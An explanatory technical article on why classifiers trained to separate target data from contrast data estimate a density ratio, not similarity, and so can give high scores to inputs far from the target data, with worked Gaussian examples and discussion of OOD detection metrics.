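# Why classifiers trained against contrast data give unreliable similarity scores far from the training data

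## What does it mean to use a classifier as a measure of similarity?

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. People also use classifiers to measure how much a new input resembles an existing dataset. Suppose the owner of an archive of animal photographs wants to score how well each new photograph fits. The owner collects a second set of photographs, such as street scenes, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. For each new photograph, the classifier returns a probability that it belongs to the animal class, which the owner reads as its similarity to the archive. A fox might get 0.95 and a crossroads 0.12. The classifier would also return a probability for a chest X-ray, even though an X-ray looks like nothing in either training set.

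In this example, the animal photographs are the target data, the street scenes are the contrast data, and the probability of the animal class is the similarity score. Stray inputs also occur in practice. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) covers the reverse case, in which a model for chest X-rays receives MRI scans or wrist X-rays. Its test sets also include ordinary photographs and images of text.

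*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI used a classifier that separated curated text from raw web pages to help choose which pages to train GPT-3 on. *SSAFE* (2026) uses the same kind of classifier to tell AI-generated images from real ones.

### The procedure

The user first gathers target data, a step already done for the archive, and then chooses contrast data. Ideally the contrast data would represent everything that is not target data, but nobody can collect that. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls such data a surrogate and warns that it may be unrelated to the inputs that arrive later. Some users take any large collection that is available, while others generate the contrast data. *FOOD* (2020), for example, uses a logistic regression to separate real training samples from artificial ones.

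A neural network then turns each input in both sets into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that produces 384 numbers for every document. Inputs with similar content tend to get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings reflects similarity in content better than the distance between two grids of pixels would.

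On these embeddings the user fits a classifier, most often a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in the embedding, plus an offset. With x for the embedding, w for the list of weights and b for the offset, the raw output, or logit, is

z = w·x + b

where the dot means "multiply each number by its weight and add up the results". The logit can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a second function, the sigmoid, squashes it into the range of a probability:

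s(x) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the embedding had only two numbers, with weights 1.5 and −0.5 and an offset of −1. A fox with the embedding (3, 1) gets a logit of 4.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3 and a score of 0.95. A crossroads at (0, 2) gets a logit of −2 and a score of 0.12. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The points with that logit form the boundary between the two classes, which is a straight line in this example and a flat surface in higher dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) explains that the logit is also the logarithm of the odds. The fox's logit of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 that it belongs with the animals rather than the streets.

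Training finds the weights and the offset. It does so by minimising the logistic loss, which charges each training example a cost:

- a target example costs −log s(x);
- a contrast example costs −log(1 − s(x)).

An animal photograph with a score of 0.95 receives a penalty of about 0.05. The penalty rises to 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 3.0 at a score of 0.05, so confident errors are penalized heavily. The loss is the average penalty over the training examples. Any feature that helps separate the two sets lowers the loss, even if it has little to do with animals. Fur helps, and so does the absence of straight edges and asphalt. X-rays are not among the training examples, so they don't affect the loss, and the score an X-ray later receives is a by-product of weights fitted to separate the two sets.

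If some flat boundary separates the two sets perfectly, increasing the length of the weight vector w always lowers the loss, so training drives that length towards infinity and the scores towards 0 and 1. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. Nait Saada and colleagues choose the penalty strength that gives the best accuracy on held-out examples. This is a sensible way to tune a classifier, but that accuracy still measures how well the classifier tells the target data from the contrast data.

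The user still needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. *SSAFE* uses a threshold of 0.5, which accepts everything on the target side of the boundary. Bandeira and colleagues consider 0.5 appropriate when the two classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error about equally serious, but rarely optimal in practice. Nait Saada and colleagues keep the top-scoring fraction of a large collection instead of setting a fixed threshold. A user who wants to recognise strange inputs usually sets the threshold so that nearly all target data held back from training passes.

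### In-distribution, near and far

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the target data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. Street scenes and X-rays are both OOD for the animal archive, but the classifier's training data included street scenes but no X-rays. Its performance on new street scenes therefore gives little information about its performance on X-rays.

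The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is not always sharp. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test suite, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right label. The medical benchmark puts blurred chest X-rays among the inputs a model should reject. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but a detector that does well under the first definition could do badly under the second.

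Researchers also divide OOD inputs by how much they resemble the target data. Near OOD inputs resemble it closely, as photographs of stuffed toys would resemble the animal archive, while far OOD inputs, such as the X-ray, do not. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues take near OOD inputs from two other collections of everyday objects, after removing 1,203 pictures that overlapped with CIFAR. Their far OOD inputs are images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

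ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, is harder to handle in this way because almost any photograph resembles something in it. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors coped with them. "Far" in that benchmark therefore means "easy to detect", so detectors do better on far OOD than on near OOD partly by construction. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) adopts the same groups but describes them as steps of increasing dissimilarity in meaning. It also adds an "extreme" group of handwritten digits and small grey images of clothing, which is far from ImageNet by any ordinary standard.

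### Two measures of success

Researchers test whether a score separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by computing it for a batch of each and comparing the results. Two metrics for this comparison are the most common in the literature.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input, with ties counted as half. Suppose four in-distribution animal photographs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images score 0.85, 0.40 and 0.10. The animal photograph has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. If the OOD images had scored 0.97, 0.92 and 0.70 instead, the animal photograph would have the higher score in only four pairs, for an AUROC of 33%. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and a value below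 50% means that OOD inputs usually score above in-distribution ones.

Only the order of the scores matters here. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of datasets exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the logit and the probability rank examples in the same order.

FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the user sets the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. A lower value is better. Suppose the in-distribution inputs are twenty animal photographs, and the two lowest scores are 0.35 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 passes nineteen of them, which is 95%. If 12 out of 50 OOD images also score 0.60 or more, FPR95 is 24%.

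A classifier can look good by AUROC and very bad by FPR95. Suppose it scores 90 of 100 animal photographs above all 100 X-rays, and the other ten below all of them. The AUROC is 90%. But to accept 95 of the animals, the threshold has to drop below every X-ray's score, so FPR95 is 100% and the filter lets every X-ray through.

Papers also differ in which inputs they treat as positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses in-distribution inputs, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues use OOD inputs, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly flags while catching 95% of the OOD inputs. Swapping the roles leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 a good deal, so readers have to check the convention before comparing FPR95 figures from different papers.

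### Two neighbouring methods

Much of the research on OOD detection concerns a different score, the confidence of an ordinary classifier. Researchers might train a network to tell cats from dogs, then treat a high probability for the winning class as a sign that the input is familiar. With several classes, the softmax function replaces the sigmoid and turns one logit per class into probabilities that add up to 1, so the network has to divide all the probability between cat and dog even when the image shows an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the aeroplane may even get a confident label if it happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs.

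Confidence can also be low on in-distribution inputs. For example, a classifier should be unsure about a photograph that shows a cat and a dog together, even though the photograph is in-distribution. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet pictures that contain objects of more than one class. Confidence-based scores separated those pictures from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

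A classifier of animals against streets uses the same mathematics as one of cats against dogs, but its classes have different roles. Cats and dogs are both target data, so the boundary between them divides the data the user cares about. The boundary between animals and streets is meant to enclose the target data, with streets representing everything outside it. This comes much closer to answering the archive owner's question, but the quality of the answer depends on how well streets represent everything that isn't an animal.

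The other related method measures how far a new embedding lies from the target data, without using any contrast data. The user can measure the distance to the nearest target example, or to the mean of the target data in units of the data's spread (the Mahalanobis distance).

### What a user expects of the score

The word "similarity" brings expectations with it, and users rarely write them down. Three of them matter for a score of this kind.

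A similarity score should be highest where the target data lie. A good AUROC does not guarantee this, because a score can rank most animals above most other images and still give its highest values to something odd. A user who keeps only the top-scoring fraction of a collection depends on those highest values.

The score should also fall as an input moves away from the target data. Research on uncertainty has a similar requirement, stated formally. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with the distance between an input and the training data. The distance has to be meaningful, so for sentences it would reflect differences in sense rather than spelling. Since nobody can check every possible point, *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) estimates distance-awareness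 from samples, by measuring the share of directions leading away from the nearest training point along which uncertainty rises.

However, distance-awareness differs somewhat from falling similarity. A contrast classifier's training data include the streets as well as the animals, and a score of 0.5 means maximum uncertainty between the two classes. Liu and colleagues show that 0.5 is the best prediction for an input from outside the training data, if one assumes the worst about what the input might be. By that standard the X-ray should score 0.5, well above the crossroads at 0.12, but the owner of the archive would want the X-ray to score near 0.

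Finally, the score should not depend on an arbitrary choice of other data. The owner asked only about resemblance to animal photographs. Street scenes were included only because logistic regression requires two classes, and kitchens or coastlines would have worked equally well. In text filtering, as Nait Saada and colleagues note, the classifier's output is often called a "quality signal", as though it were a property of the document alone. A user who takes that name literally would expect the classifier to rank documents in roughly the same order whatever contrast data it was trained on.

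## What quantity does such a classifier estimate?

Suppose the owner of the animal archive had unlimited photographs of both kinds and a model flexible enough to give any score to any input. Training would then converge to one particular function. Any flaw in that function would come from the method, since better training could not remove it.

The function depends on two probability densities. A density is the probability per unit of volume around a point, so it is higher where a source produces more examples. Here p(x) is the density of the target data at x, and q(x) is the density of the contrast data at x. If the classifier works on embeddings, p and q are densities over embeddings, and two photographs with the same embedding get the same score.

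### The best possible score

Assume equal numbers of target and contrast examples. Averaged over an endless supply of both, the logistic loss at an input x with score s is (apart from a constant factor of one half)

L(s) = −p(x) log s − q(x) log(1 − s)

A fully flexible model can choose s separately at every x, so it is enough to minimise this expression one point at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives −p/s + q/(1 − s) = 0, or p(1 − s) = qs, and therefore

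s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The second derivative, p/s² + q/(1 − s)², is positive, so this is a minimum. Dividing the numerator and denominator by q(x) gives a score of r/(r + 1), where r = p(x)/q(x) is the density ratio. The score increases with r, and its logit is log r.

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the same function and interpret it as the probability that x came from the target data, given that it came from one of the two datasets. If all later inputs come from those two sources, as when the only stray photographs are more street scenes of the same kind, this is the best possible score. An X-ray comes from neither source, so the assumption behind the probability is false.

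### A common input and a rare one

A small example shows how the density ratio differs from similarity. Suppose the photographs fall into a short list of kinds, and treat each kind as a single input, so that densities become simple shares. Input A is a dog on a pavement, which makes up 30% of the animal photographs and 30% of the street scenes. Input B is a jellyfish. It makes up 0.1% of the animal photographs and 0.001% of the street scenes, where it turns up on the odd aquarium poster. With 100,000 photographs in each set, the counts are:

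| Input | Target examples | Contrast examples | Density ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dog on a pavement | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B, jellyfish | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

The jellyfish scores far higher than the dog, although jellyfish are 300 times rarer in the archive. Of the 101 jellyfish pictures in the two sets, 100 come from the archive, so 0.99 is the correct probability that such a picture came from there. But the owner expected the score to be highest where the target data are most concentrated, and even a perfect classifier does not do that. Someone who keeps only the top-scoring photographs will therefore keep jellyfish before dogs.

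The owner also expected the score not to depend on an arbitrary choice of other data, but it does. If kitchen photographs replace the street scenes, 0.01% of them include a dog on a pavement, and jellyfish are as rare as before, the dog's density ratio becomes 3,000 and its score 0.9997. The dog now outranks the jellyfish, although the archive has not changed.

The same quantity causes less confusion when it is called a relative density ratio. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (Xu, Wei and Ma, 2025) uses it to find where an image generator's output departs from real images. The ratio is p / (½(p + q)), where p is the density of real images and q is the density of generated ones. It is exactly twice the ideal score, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 1 where the two densities match. A value near 2 marks real images that the generator rarely produces,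 whether or not they are typical real images.

Still, one argument for preferring the ratio is that the density of continuous inputs depends on how one measures volume. Putting brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, stretches some regions and shrinks others, so two inputs can swap places when ranked by density. The density ratio does not change, because p and q change by the same factor at each point. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han et al., 2023) notes that this holds for any one-to-one transformation of the inputs.

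Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) point out in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that "rare" always means rare relative to some reference distribution, and that many popular density methods implicitly assume a uniform one. Contrast data make the reference explicit. This is a good argument for having a reference, but it gives the owner of the archive no reason to think that street scenes are the right one.

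### Unequal class sizes

Real datasets are seldom the same size. With λ contrast examples for every target example, the same derivation gives

s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λq(x)) = r / (r + λ)

With ten street scenes for every animal photograph, the dog's score falls from 0.50 to 0.09 and the jellyfish's from 0.99 to 0.91. Every logit drops by log 10, about 2.3. Since r/(r + λ) rises with r for any λ, the order of the scores doesn't change, and neither do AUROC and FPR95.

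The meaning of a fixed threshold does change. A threshold of 0.5 accepts an input when its density ratio exceeds λ, so with ten times as many street scenes as archive examples, it accepts only inputs more than ten times as dense in the archive as on the streets. Steinwart and colleagues define an observation as anomalous if its density relative to the reference is at or below some level ρ. They show that the cut-off falls exactly at a score of 0.5 if target examples make up a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the training data. For ρ = 10, one training example in eleven should be a target example.

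All this holds for the ideal classifier. An ordinary logistic regression usually cannot match the true ratio everywhere, so a different mix of classes changes which errors matter most in the fit. This can shift the direction of the weight vector, which can change the ranking.

### Inputs that neither dataset contains

For an X-ray, p and q may both be zero. The formula then gives 0/0, and the loss at that point becomes

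L(s) = −0 · log s − 0 · log(1 − s) = 0

for every s between 0 and 1. A score of 0.01 for the X-ray costs exactly as much as a score of 0.99, so training has no preference between them.

The theorems in this area all have a condition that excludes such points. The proof by Srivastava and colleagues shows that minimising the loss recovers the log density ratio wherever the mixture of training data has positive density, and only there. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend contrast data that cover the whole input space, so that the ideal score exists for every input. Steinwart and colleagues set the ratio to 0 by convention where both densities are zero. That convention would suit the owner of the archive, since it gives the X-ray a score of 0, but minimising the loss does nothing to make the classifier follow it.

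A trained model's functional form determines the score it returns for the X-ray. Logistic regression computes w·x + b for every input, so for an X-ray it extends the slope it fitted between animals and streets into a region where it had no examples. Neural networks extend their fit in other ways. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the errors in their ratio estimates arise because a common type of network extrapolates linearly beyond the data.

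If only one density is zero, the ideal score exists but can be uninformative. An input that occurs only in the contrast data scores 0, as the user wants, but one that occurs only in the target data scores 1, however rare it is. If neither cows nor whales appear in the street scenes, both score 1, even if the archive has a thousand cows for every whale.

Real densities are rarely exactly zero. A bell curve, for instance, is positive everywhere. The density ratio of an X-ray therefore usually exists, but it is the quotient of two tiny numbers and can take any value. With p = 10⁻⁴⁰ and q = 10⁻⁵⁰, the ideal score is almost exactly 1. A training set of realistic size would include no examples from that region, so in practice the data constrain the fitted model there no more than if both densities were zero.

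### From the ratio back to the density

Researchers in anomaly detection had been training classifiers against artificial data, as a rule of thumb, before anyone worked out what such classifiers estimate. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2004), in *Density Level Detection is Classification*, showed that anomaly detection can be treated as an ordinary two-class problem. Their longer 2005 paper argues that this justifies the rule of thumb, provided the artificial data come from a well-chosen distribution.

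Statisticians have used the same link in the other direction, to recover p itself. Since the ideal logit is log p(x) − log q(x), anyone who knows q can add it back:

log p(x) = z(x) + log q(x)

For the dog, the logit is 0 and log q is −1.2, so they add up to −1.2, the logarithm of 0.30. For the jellyfish, the logit is 4.6 and log q is −11.5, so they add up to −6.9, the logarithm of 0.001. The dog again ranks above the jellyfish, as it should in a ranking by density. The owner of the archive can't add log q, because nobody has a formula for the density of street scenes.

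Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, built a general method on this idea. Many statistical models specify only the shape of a density and leave out the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. That constant is often impractical to compute in high dimensions, so their method treats it as one more parameter. The user generates noise from a known distribution and trains a logistic regression to tell the data from the noise, using the model's log density minus the noise's log density as the logit. Fitting the regression estimates the shape and the constant together.

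The longer account, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012), credits a 2009 textbook with an earlier discussion of density estimation by logistic regression. It adds a proof that the method also works for models whose normalizing constant is unknown. The proof requires noise wherever there are data. For example, if the data are all positive numbers and the noise is all negative, the method cannot recover the density.

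A similarity score depends on q however many contrast examples there are, because it is used without adding log q back. That paper does show that the choice of noise distribution affects the accuracy of the estimate less and less as the number of noise examples per data example grows. When the noise has the same distribution as the data, and the model needs no extra constant, the variance of the estimate is twice the theoretical optimum with one noise example per data example, and 1.1 times the optimum with ten. But these results describe the estimate of p after the user has added log q back, and they assume that the model can represent the true density.

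Gutmann and Hyvärinen also advise choosing noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance. If the noise is very different, the classification task may be so easy that the classifier learns little about the data's structure.

### Detectors with the same ideal ranking

A user who wants to rank inputs by p alone could choose contrast data for which q is the same everywhere. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, uniform random noise works because its density is 1 at every point. The ideal score becomes p/(p + λ), which rises with p, so the dog outranks the jellyfish. Bitterwolf and colleagues use this to prove that ranking inputs by their density is equivalent to ranking them by the score of an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise.

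They treat the result mainly as an argument against density scores for images. Telling photographs from noise is easy, so it is hard to see why a classifier trained to do it would learn anything useful about other kinds of photograph. In theory the noise covers the whole space of images, but in practice no sample from it will ever be a recognisable X-ray.

Three other well-known detectors turn out to rank inputs by p/q, at least in their ideal form:

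- **Likelihood ratios.** The user fits one generative model to the target data and another to background data, then divides one density by the other. This gives p/q directly.
- **A background class.** A classifier for K kinds of animal gets an extra class, K + 1, for all the contrast data. One minus the probability of the extra class is the chance that the input is an animal, which is the ideal score again.
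- **Energy.** The energy of an input is −log Σ exp(f_k), where f_k is the logit of class k. Training pushes the energy down towards a level m_in on target data and up towards a higher level m_out on contrast data. The optimal energy is m_out − s(x)(m_out − m_in), so it falls in a straight line as the ideal score s(x) rises.

The third equivalence is the least obvious, since the energy method began as an attempt to make a classifier's logits behave like a density. All of these statements assume unlimited data and unrestricted models. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a method can approach this limit arbitrarily slowly, and that each way of training has its own biases before reaching it. Two detectors that would rank inputs identically in the limit can therefore disagree about a particular X-ray.

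### What class labels add

Outlier Exposure does not fit this pattern exactly. It trains an ordinary classifier for the K target classes and also trains it to give every class the same probability, 1/K, on a large and varied set of unrelated images. The similarity score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class.

Among the training examples that look like x, a share s(x) are target examples, with their usual mix of labels. The rest are contrast examples, for which the classifier is trained to give each of the K classes equal probability. The best prediction for x averages these two label distributions, weighted by their shares. This score therefore estimates s(x)m(x) + (1 − s(x))/K, where m(x) is the highest class probability that an ideal classifier of target data alone would give x.

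Bitterwolf and colleagues compare this score with two others that a user can compute from a classifier with a background class:

- s₁(x) = s(x), the ideal score of the two-class discriminator;
- s₂(x) = s(x) · m(x), the highest probability among the target classes;
- s₃(x) = s(x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K, the Outlier Exposure score.

Suppose the archive has ten species. One photograph is almost certainly of an animal but is equally likely to show a fox or a dog, so s = 0.95 and m = 0.5. Another shows an unmistakable horse on a busy street, with s = 0.6 and m = 1. The first photograph scores higher under s₁ (0.95 to 0.60), but the horse scores higher under s₂ (0.60 to 0.48) and s₃ (0.64 to 0.48).

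The second and third scores look nearly the same, but subtracting 1/K can matter a great deal. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with one-euro coins. Each coin has a national side, which differs by country, and a common side, which does not. The task is to name the issuing country from a photograph of one side, and the contrast data are photographs of poker chips. For a common side, the best a classifier can do is to give every country the same probability. With twenty countries, the ideal scores are:

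| Photograph | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| National side of a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side of a coin | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Outlier Exposure cannot tell the common side of a coin from a poker chip, because it trains the classifier to spread probability evenly across countries for poker chips, which is also the correct answer for a common side. Any two-class discriminator could tell them apart. The score s₂ also separates them, but only by 0.05. If the discriminator gave the chip a small score of s = 0.1 and the classifier assigned it confidently to one country, the chip could score as high as 0.1, which is more than the coin.

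In most archives, few target examples are as ambiguous as the common side of a coin. The class term also makes the score less dependent on the choice of contrast data, because an input gets a high s₂ only if the discriminator accepts it and the classifier recognises it. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ as the safest option when the user doesn't know what kinds of input will arrive. For an X-ray, though, m(x) is as undefined as s(x), because the labelled animal photographs contain nothing like it either.

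## Why can a distant point score higher than a near one?

Training does not constrain the X-ray's score, so the score depends on the form of the model. Logistic regression is simple enough that we can work out its behaviour far from the data with a little geometry.

### Distance from a boundary

The logit w·x + b is zero on the boundary between the two classes. To see what it measures elsewhere, Bandeira and colleagues split an input x into two parts, the nearest point x* on the boundary and a step of length r at right angles to it:

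x = x* + r · w/‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Since x* has a logit of 0, the logit of x is r‖w‖, and therefore

r = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖

Here r is the signed distance from the boundary, positive on the target side and negative on the contrast side. The logit is r times a constant, so it does not include the distance from x to the target data.

The fox from the first example had the embedding (3, 1). The classifier's weights were 1.5 and −0.5 and its offset was −1, so the fox's logit was 3, which puts it 1.9 units from the boundary. Two other photographs each lie 31.6 units from the fox. One is at (33, −9), straight away from the boundary as measured from the fox, and its logit is 53. The other is at (13, 31), in a direction parallel to the boundary, so its logit is still 3.

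With a linear score, half of all directions from any starting point raise the logit without limit, and the other half lower it. The owner of the archive expected the score to fall as an input moves in any direction away from the animals. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because it only shifts the boundary, and the accepted region is still a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface.

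In a space with many dimensions, most directions run nearly parallel to the boundary. If an embedding has 384 numbers, a step of length 10 in a random direction typically moves the input about 0.5 units (10 divided by the square root of 384) towards the boundary or away from it. An input can therefore differ from the target data in hundreds of ways and keep almost the same score, as long as w gives those differences little weight.

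### An example with a perfect fit

Suppose embeddings have two numbers. The target data form a round, bell-shaped cloud around (0, 0), and the contrast data form an identical cloud around (4, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the usual notation, the target is N((0,0), I) and the contrast is N((4,0), I). Apart from a constant that both share, the log densities are

log p(x) = −½(x₁² + x₂²)

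log q(x) = −½((x₁ − 4)² + x₂²)

The ideal logit is the difference between them. The terms in x₂ cancel, and so do the squares of x₁, which leaves

z(x) = 8 − 4x₁

| Point | Mahalanobis distance from the target mean | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the target mean | 0 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (−10, 0) | 10 | 48 | 1 − 10⁻²¹ |
| (0, 100) | 100 | 8 | 0.9997 |

The point (1.5, 0) is an ordinary member of the target data, since about 32% of target examples lie farther from the mean. Fewer than one in 10²¹ lie as far out as (−10, 0), yet that point has by far the highest score in the table. Its density is about 3 × 10⁻²³ under the target distribution and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ under the contrast distribution. Neither source would ever produce it in practice, but the score depends only on the ratio of the two densities, and the contrast density is far smaller. At (0, 100) both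 densities are smaller still. Moving a point up or down changes both by the same factor, so (0, 100) has the same score as the target mean, even though it is 100 units away.

The problem is harder to see in the probabilities, because double-precision arithmetic rounds the score of (−10, 0) to exactly 1 and three of the four points look about equally similar to the target data. Other ways of bounding the ratio have the same limitation. For example, the relative density ratio that Xu and colleagues use is twice the ideal score, so it ranks the points in the same order.

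Even a perfectly fitted classifier would give these scores. In the example above, the true log density ratio is 8 − 4x₁, which is linear, so logistic regression can represent it exactly, and the best possible classifier gives (−10, 0) a logit of 48. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) makes the same point with two bell curves of standard deviation 1 centred at m and −m. The exact log ratio there is 2mx, and with unlimited data a logistic regression would reach the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

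The slope also gets steeper as the two datasets move apart. If the contrast mean moves from (4, 0) to (8, 0), the logit becomes 32 − 8x₁, and its value at (−10, 0) rises from 48 to 112. Contrast data that are easier to tell from the target therefore produce more extreme scores on the side of the target away from the contrast data. If the samples are separable, the fitted slope can become steeper than the true one.

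A test on held-out data from the two sources would not reveal any of this. Suppose the user tests the logit 8 − 4x₁ against three round clusters of stray inputs, each with spread 1:

| Centre of the stray inputs | AUROC of the logit | FPR95 of the logit | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), new contrast data | 99.8% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| (0, 100) | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| (−10, 0) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

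The classifier separates target examples from new contrast data slightly better than distance does. This is expected, because no score can separate those two sources better than their density ratio, which the classifier is trained to estimate. But it does no better than guessing at separating target examples from the cluster around (0, 100), and it ranks almost every point in the cluster around (−10, 0) above every target example.

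### Unequal spreads

The squares cancelled in that example because the two clouds had the same spread. With unequal spreads they remain, and far from the data they dominate everything else. Let the target be N(0, 1) on a single axis and the contrast N(0, σ²), with the same mean but a standard deviation of σ. The log ratio is

z(x) = log σ − (x²/2)(1 − 1/σ²)

If σ is greater than 1, the bracket is positive and the score falls with distance in both directions. If σ is less than 1, the bracket is negative and the score rises.

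| x | Logit and score for σ = 2 | Logit and score for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 (0.67) | −0.7 (0.33) |
| 2 | −0.8 (0.31) | 5.3 (0.995) |
| 4 | −5.3 (0.005) | 23.3 (over 0.9999) |

With the broad contrast, the score falls with distance from the target mean, as a user would hope, but with the narrow contrast it rises with distance. The target mean then has the lowest score on the whole axis.

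When the means differ too, a broader contrast still gives the ratio a peak, but not at the target mean. An appendix to *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) has the general formula. With means μ_p and μ_q and standard deviations σ_p and σ_q, the turning point is at

x = (σ_q² μ_p − σ_p² μ_q) / (σ_q² − σ_p²)

For a target of N(0, 1) and a contrast with mean 4 and spread 2, this puts the peak at −1.3, slightly beyond the target mean on the side away from the contrast data, which might be tolerable. But if the contrast has a spread of 1.1, the peak moves out to −19, so a contrast only slightly broader than the target is not much better than one of equal spread.

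If the contrast data has a smaller spread than the target data, the turning point is a minimum. With a contrast spread of 0.5, the minimum is at 5.3, just beyond the contrast mean, and the score rises again after it. A point at 10.7 then has the same score as the target mean, even though all the contrast data lies between them. If an archive owner uses a narrow set of street scenes as contrast data, images even less like animals than the street scenes could score as animals.

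The same problem arises in importance weighting, where researchers study one population with a sample from another and count each example p/q times to make up for the difference. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, note that these weights have no upper limit even for two bell curves with equal spread but different means. They also consider a sampling distribution with spread 1 and a target with spread 10, both centred at 0. In a sample of 5,000, the most extreme point would lie about 4 units out, and its weight would be roughly 4,600 times the weight at the centre. A few such points outweigh the rest of the sample, and ranking the sample by p/q would put those same points at the top.

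In a test of this effect on a simple two-dimensional learning task, a classifier that used the weights still had an error close to 50% after 5,000 examples when the sampling distribution had 0.3 times the target's spread. At 0.75 times the spread, the classifier learned the task fairly quickly.

A value of 0.75 was enough, even though the ratio has no maximum for any value below 1, because an average can still be reliable with very large weights if they are rare enough. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, study estimates of rare-event probabilities that depend on the same kind of ratio. They prove that the variance of such an estimate is finite if the sampling distribution is a mixture of bell curves and each has more than half the target's variance in every direction. On one axis, that means a spread above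 0.71. A similarity score has to meet a stricter condition, because a ranking puts the rare, very large values first instead of averaging them with the rest.

### Every direction counts

For embeddings with many numbers, the spread in each direction matters. Write Σ_p and Σ_q for the covariance matrices of the target and contrast data, which record the variance in every direction. If both have the same mean, the log ratio is a constant minus

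½ (x − m)ᵀ (Σ_p⁻¹ − Σ_q⁻¹) (x − m)

where m is the common mean. The score falls in every direction if the matrix in the middle is positive definite, which is the same as saying that the contrast data have more variance than the target data in every direction. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) uses this condition to keep such a ratio bounded, and notes that a single negative eigenvalue breaks it. In other words, one direction in which the contrast data are narrower is enough to send the score to infinity along that direction.

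Checking the embedding one number at a time can miss a direction in which the contrast data vary less than the target data. Suppose the target data have a variance of 1 in every direction, while each of the two coordinates of the contrast data has a variance of 2. If the contrast coordinates have a covariance of 1.5, the contrast data have a variance of 3.5 along one diagonal but only 0.5 along the other. The logit is then 0.3 at the mean the two datasets share and 25.3 at the point (5, −5), which lies on the narrow diagonal, about seven of the target's standard deviations from the mean. An embedding of 384 numbers has many more directions that could be narrow without any single coordinate showing it.

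A small amount of broad contrast data can change the scores far from the target. Lorek and colleagues point out that one sufficiently broad component can control the tails of a whole mixture, even if the other components are narrow. Suppose the target is again N(0, 1), but 99% of the contrast data have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the remaining 1% have a standard deviation of 2. The ideal score at x = 6 is now 0.0003, whereas with only the narrow contrast data it would be almost 1. The score at x = 2 is still 0.97, compared with about a third at the target mean, so the broad data lower the scores in the far tail but leave high scores between the tail and the mean.

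A linear model cannot reproduce the ideal score described so far. In a favourable case, the target is N(0, 1) and the contrast has the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. The true log ratio peaks at 0 and falls symmetrically on both sides, so the best linear approximation has a weight of zero and every input scores 0.5. If the contrast mean moves to 4, the fitted line slopes down towards the contrast data and rises without limit in the other direction, although the true ratio peaks at −1.3 and falls beyond that point.

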